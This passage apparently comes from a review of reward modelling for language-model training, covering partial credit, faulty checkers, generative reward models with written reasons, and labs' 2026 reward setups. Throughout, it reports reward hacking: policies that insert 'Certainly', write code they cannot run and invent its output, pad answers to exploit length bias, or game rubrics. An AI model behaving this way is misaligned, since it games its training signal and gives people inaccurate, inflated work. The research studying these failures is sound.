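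The choice of ground truth mattered much more than the choice of measure. When the team replaced ArmoRM with Skywork V2 8B as the ground truth and trained the smaller Llama policy again, the correlation was about 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for harm-aware accuracy. With ArmoRM, the correlation for ordinary accuracy had been slightly negative.

Part of this jump probably arises because five of the 13 reward models in the new test were Skywork V2 models, like the judge. They probably score responses somewhat as the judge does, which would raise both their accuracy and their policies' results. Without these five models, the correlations fall to about 0.5 and 0.7. The weak correlations in the main experiment may therefore reflect properties of ArmoRM as much as those of ranking accuracy.

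### Partial credit

The same theory applies to tasks that a program can check. Suppose a prompt sets two requirements, and the policy meets only the easy one in 50% of its answers, both in 1%, and neither in 49%. If each requirement earns 0.5 points, the average score is 0.26. Answers that meet only the easy requirement have an advantage of 0.24, and fully correct ones have 0.74. Multiplying each advantage by the probability of that kind of answer gives 0.12 and 0.0074, so training reinforces the half-correct answers 16 times as strongly. If only full correctness earns a point, the half-correct answers score slightly below average.

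Shang and colleagues tested this by adding two instructions to each of 4,000 prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One pair of instructions required the answer to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. With partial credit, the policy learned only to start with a verb. With all-or-nothing rewards, it learned both rules in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Another pair required the answer to contain exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The policy followed these two rules about equally often at the start of training, and both kinds of reward worked.

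The failed runs show that all-or-nothing rewards can keep a policy from learning. If one answer in 10,000 is fully correct, only about 14% of the 1,536-answer training batches would contain one. In the rest, every answer scores 0 and the policy learns nothing. Shang and colleagues also found pairs of instructions that the policy learned with partial credit but not without it, even though one instruction was much easier than the other.

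Other researchers have encountered both sides of this trade-off. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) grades answers against a checklist and gives partial credit so that the policy can learn from answers that meet only some of the criteria, but it acknowledges that this also rewards incomplete answers. In programming, *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that rewards for partial success are biased in a way that misguides training. It proposes weighting the tests because some are harder than others. Without weights, a program that passes nine easy tests and fails the only hard one would still earn 90% of the reward.

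### Errors in automatic checks

Experiments with deliberately faulty checkers give the most direct evidence that equal error rates can have unequal effects. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums with decimals and added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, learning slowed, but the models switched to other formats and ended up almost as good as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were only roughly right, nearly every answer soon earned a reward, and progress stopped early.

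When a checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, the effect on training depended on the word. With "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to valid reasoning, and their results levelled off below those of normal training. With "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that 85.6% of answers were correct with a perfect checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

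Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on how often the model used the word at the start, multiplied by the advantage the word gave. This resembles the product π(y)A(y) in the policy gradient update. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker with errors on one side of the right answer caused a collapse, while a checker with the same errors on both sides, and so a strictly higher error rate, only made progress level off.

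Random errors are less dangerous because a policy can't learn to trigger them. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B solved 72% of MATH500 problems after training with rewards flipped for 40% of questions, versus 76% after training without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, so how many errors training can tolerate depends on the policy.

Results are similar for graders whose errors occur naturally. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), language models graded answers to medical, legal and financial questions against written criteria. The team measured each grader's agreement with three stronger models using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement. On difficult medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while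 training with Qwen3 8B left the policy worse than it was before training. A grader with an F1 of 0.54 gave poor results, so agreement was still useful for ruling out very weak graders.

Plesner and colleagues did not run controlled repeats, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. They also did not examine which of the graders' errors caused the damage. They suggest that knowing this could help developers choose graders more effectively than relying on overall agreement.

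## Reward models that explain their verdicts: right choices for wrong reasons

An ordinary reward model outputs a number without showing what it is based on. A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and two answers, compares the answers in writing and then picks one. Researchers can check the written reasons, and they have found that many choices counted as correct in tests of ranking accuracy come with bad reasons.

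Developers usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on preference pairs, with a reward of 1 for picking the labelled winner and 0 otherwise. This rewards ranking accuracy but leaves the written comparison ungraded. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that generative models gain more from size than models that output only a score. Across seven benchmarks, the generative model RM-R1 averaged 57.6% accuracy with 7 billion parameters and 70.4% with 32 billion. The best score-only models averaged 68.7% with 8 billion and 71.8% with 70 billion.

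### From verdicts to rewards

DPO can use pairwise verdicts directly, but policy gradient training needs a reward for each answer. One solution, used in the *R-Align* experiments, is to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer and give it +1 if the reward model prefers it to the reference and −1 if not. If the policy wins with probability p, the reward variance is 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when the policy wins half the time but only 0.19 when it wins 95% of the time, so there is little training signal once the policy almost always beats the reference.

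Developers can also compare the policy's answers with each other. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes comparing every pair, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 answers. For an earlier model, described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the company arranged the answers in a circle and compared each with the next, which takes only 16. Wang, Wang and colleagues used a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses.

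All these methods reduce the verdicts to one number per answer. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each answer has one win and one loss, so all three get the same reward, and the rewards used to train the policy don't show that the preferences were circular.

### Pairwise-RL

Llama 2's developers trained their reward models on pairs of answers but then used them to score answers one at a time. Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) worried that separate scores aren't comparable across prompts. Their method, Pairwise-RL, developed at ByteDance and described in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, compares answers in pairs during policy training as well.

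Their reward model writes no explanation. It only answers yes or no when asked whether one answer is better than another. Such models tend to favour an answer because of its position, so the team asks twice, with the order swapped, and averages the two probabilities:

r(y) = ½ · [P(y wins | y shown first) + P(y wins | y shown second)].

An answer identical to the reference gets 0.5, and no answer can get more than 1. The cap limits the damage from rare, very large errors, because a policy that gives an overrated answer one time in a thousand can raise its average reward by at most 0.001. It doesn't help against small errors that affect many answers.

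On ByteDance's own test pairs, the pairwise reward model was 69.5% accurate, compared with 65.8% for a conventional one. On unfamiliar prompts, accuracy was 74.4% and 70.9%, and on RewardBench the two models were comparable. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot with each method. Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, and standard PPO scored 50.9. On public tests, Pairwise-RL scored 4 points higher than PPO on the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench and 2.4 higher on IFEval, but 1.5 lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

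These gains are consistent with the Llama 2 claim, because the more accurate reward model produced the better chatbot. But the experiment also changed the range of the rewards and added a reference answer, so accuracy may not be the reason the chatbot improved.

The choice of reference also affected the results. Xu and colleagues used as the reference the best of n answers from the starting chatbot, as picked by a conventional reward model. In tests on a smaller chatbot, the final result rose from 39.2 with n = 1 to 41.7 with n = 30, then fell to 41.2 with n = 50. They attribute the decline to the conventional reward model, whose top choices become less trustworthy as n grows. The decline is small enough to be noise, but it is consistent with overoptimisation.

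### How a shortcut passes a ranking test

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good and half are bad. Long answers make up 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. One reward model gives a score of 1 to every long answer and 0 to every short one. Another scores answers on their content, giving 1 to those it classifies as good and 0 to the rest. It classifies 70% of answers correctly, and its mistakes are random.

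We test both models on pairs of one good and one bad answer, and toss a coin when the scores are equal. The length model is right in the 49% of pairs where only the good answer is long, and in half of the 42% where both answers have the same length, for a total of 70%. The content model also gets 70%. They are equally useful in best-of-N, since an answer with a score of 1 is good 70% of the time under either model.

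Policy gradient training separates them, because the policy can change the length of its answers without changing their quality:

| Policy | Good answers | Average reward, length model | Average reward, content model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Makes every answer long, same content | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Makes every answer good, 70% of them long | 100% | 0.7 | 0.7 |

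The length model rewards padding more than being right, and padding is probably easier to learn. Once every answer is long, the length model's accuracy on the policy's answers is 50%. The test result of 70% was correct, but it depended on a correlation between length and quality that training then removed.

The same can happen with bullet points or a confident tone. Developers can test for such shortcuts with pairs in which the worse answer has the more appealing style, such as those in RM-Bench. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *RightDiff* that ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scores 90.4% on RewardBench but only 67.7% on RM-Bench. Their own generative model scores 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. It lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material, such as a factual error, or immaterial, such as length that the user didn't ask for, then bases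 its criteria on the material ones.

### Checking the reasons

Written reasons can reveal a shortcut even when the verdict is right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example in which a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100. Human experts preferred the second of two answers, mainly because the first left out the product's name and exceeded 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 picked the second answer and gave both reasons. The smaller o3-mini also picked it, but praised its emoji and its label "Under 100 Characters". A policy trained with o3-mini could learn to add that label to advertisements of any length.

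*R-Align*, from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, measures how often reward models make the right choice for the wrong reasons. Google's Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation for each preference pair. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, it combines comments from human annotators. RewardBench 2 and PPE contain only labels, so Gemini writes a justification for the labeled preference. It then extracts the decisive factors from the reference explanation and checks whether the reward model's explanation names them. For example, the reward model's explanation fails if it cites tone when the reference cites a calculation error.

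Label accuracy is the usual ranking accuracy. The F-Score (short for fidelity score, and unrelated to the F1 statistic) counts a pair only if both the verdict and the explanation are right:

F-Score = label accuracy × (1 − share of right verdicts with unsound reasons).

The generative reward model RRM-32B picked the right answer in 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but its reasons were unsound in 59.0% of those pairs. Its F-Score, the share of all pairs where it gave the right answer for sound reasons, is therefore 0.747 × 0.41, or 30.6%.

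The method has some weaknesses. When asked to justify a label, Gemini will give a respectable reason even if the annotator simply liked the longer answer. Two people can also prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Gemini had the fewest unsound reasons of all the models tested, as expected given that it also wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches. Its grading agreed closely with human judgements, with an F1 of 0.90, but this was checked on only 53 cases from one reward model.

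### What seven policies can show

The team used generative reward models to train copies of Qwen3-8B with PPO. It averaged the results over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general conversation. No human raters took part, and language models judge some of the conversation benchmarks. The starting policy averaged 53.9. The accuracy figures here are for HelpSteer3:

| Reward model | Label accuracy | Right verdicts with unsound reasons | F-Score | Policy's average |
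|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% | collapsed |

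*R-Align* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.37 between label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and the policy's average, compared with 0.95 for the F-Score. It doesn't state how many policies it used to calculate these correlations, but the published figures are consistent with the seven in the table.

The low correlation for label accuracy comes largely from RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed despite its ordinary accuracy. The scores of the other six give a very different result:

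| Correlation with the policy's average | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy, as reported | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| F-Score, as reported | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Label accuracy, without RRM-32B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| F-Score, without RRM-32B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The F-Score still does better, but with six policies the differences could easily be chance. Its clearest advantage is that a developer would have seen a warning about RRM-32B in the F-Score but not in label accuracy, though one collapse isn't enough to show how reliable that warning is.

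The fairest comparison is between the two trained 8-billion-parameter reward models. Their label accuracies differ by at most 0.6 points on each of the three benchmarks, yet the one trained on reasons as well as verdicts led to a policy that scored 2.1 points higher. That policy did better on WildBench (89.2 vs. 84.3) and on a 2025 mathematics competition (64.2 vs. 58.3), but worse at following instructions on IFBench (26.9 vs. 30.3). If repeated runs confirm the result, it is evidence that sound reasons in a reward model help the policy in ways that label accuracy doesn't measure.

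### Training on written criticism

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If it finds the real flaw in 60% of pairs and guesses in the rest, it will be right in 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training that rewards all correct verdicts equally reinforces the bad reasoning along with the good. This problem is much smaller in mathematics, because few wrong derivations end in the right number.

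On HelpSteer3, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed criticism with 26% of its right verdicts, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 did so with 44%. They therefore gave reward models a bonus when a verdict was right and its main arguments matched those of human annotators, while a wrong verdict still received no reward. Most datasets have no written human criticism, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus and kept updating it as the reward model's writing changed.

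With this training, a 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged about 63% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with about 62% when only verdicts counted. The difference was much larger when the team used reward models to choose among a chatbot's answers to HumanEval+, a programming test. This table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Answers sampled | Reward model trained on verdicts | Reward model trained on verdicts and criticism |
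|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 75.0 | 86.0 |

With the first reward model, sampling more answers made the results slightly worse.

The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot with each reward model and compared the two chatbots on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult prompts. The chatbot trained with the criticism-based reward model won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, with the rest tied. These figures are averages over four AI judges. The margin was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but only 6 with Kimi K2.5. The winning chatbot's answers were shorter, so a preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

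Wang, Liu and colleagues broke human explanations into separate points and used them to train a reward model. When the model reached the right verdict, they rewarded it in proportion to how well it recovered those points, with more credit for listing them first. A chatbot trained with this reward model scored 69.1% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard v2, compared with 62.0% for one trained with a verdict-only reward model. On the other prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

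They also found that verdict-only training made the reasons worse. The share of points that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They call right verdicts for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different goals, and nothing here suggests such intent.

In both experiments, the reward model that gave better reasons was also more accurate. The Qwen team's model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, another test of judges, while its verdict-only counterpart scored 84.9% and 75.7%. The better chatbots are therefore consistent with the Llama 2 claim, and may even support it if learning to give good reasons makes a reward model more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

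A written reason may also have little to do with the verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the reward model's verdicts began to contradict those reasons.

### When judges without reasons trained better policies

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing with judges that only name the winner. The task was creative writing, where no program can check the answer. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes supplied the labels and judged the final policies.

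At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs than the judges that gave no reasons. The team then trained policies with online DPO, in which the judge labels fresh pairs of answers from the current policy. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judge that gave no reasons produced the better policy.

In one comparison, a more accurate judge produced a better policy only if policy training stopped early. Training had raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge peaked at an Elo rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the original judge stood at 542.

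This doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The team trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. It rewarded the reasoning judges only for their verdicts, and that kind of training made reasons worse in the Qwen team's experiment. The reference model also gave verdicts without reasons, so the answer-only judges may have shared some of its tendencies. A smaller follow-up with a different AI judge was inconclusive. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

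### How laboratories combine rewards in 2026

DeepSeek no longer uses reward models that output only a score, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It grades easily checked tasks with simple rules and test cases, and the rest with rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs little human annotation. A policy that grades itself might overlook its own mistakes, though the company describes the scoring as highly robust.

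StepFun's system, described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), has more separate parts. Rules check logic, code and instruction following, while a model checks answers in science and mathematics. For open-ended conversation, a generative reward model estimates the probability that an answer beats a fixed reference, with a penalty for excess length. Answers with invented citations or overconfident claims get no reward. For research reports, a language model marks each rubric criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun converts these marks to two levels because the middle mark often differed from experts' judgments.

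Most of these systems have to handle length separately. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that outputs grew quickly during training, but mostly in the policy's private reasoning. The reward model never saw that reasoning, so the growth didn't come from the policy exploiting a bias toward long answers. NVIDIA's team added a bonus for outputs that were shorter than others for the same prompt.

Rubrics don't remove the underlying problem either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The policy had become better at meeting the listed criteria but, according to the judges without the rubric, worse overall.

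When describing their reward models, neither DeepSeek nor StepFun cites ranking accuracy as the reason for its choice. StepFun added a second model that lowers the reward model's training reward for reaching a right verdict through flawed logic. It reports that this improved the chatbot by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark in tests lasting 200 training steps. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar written criteria in the training or data pipelines of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that companies often document these practices only partly.
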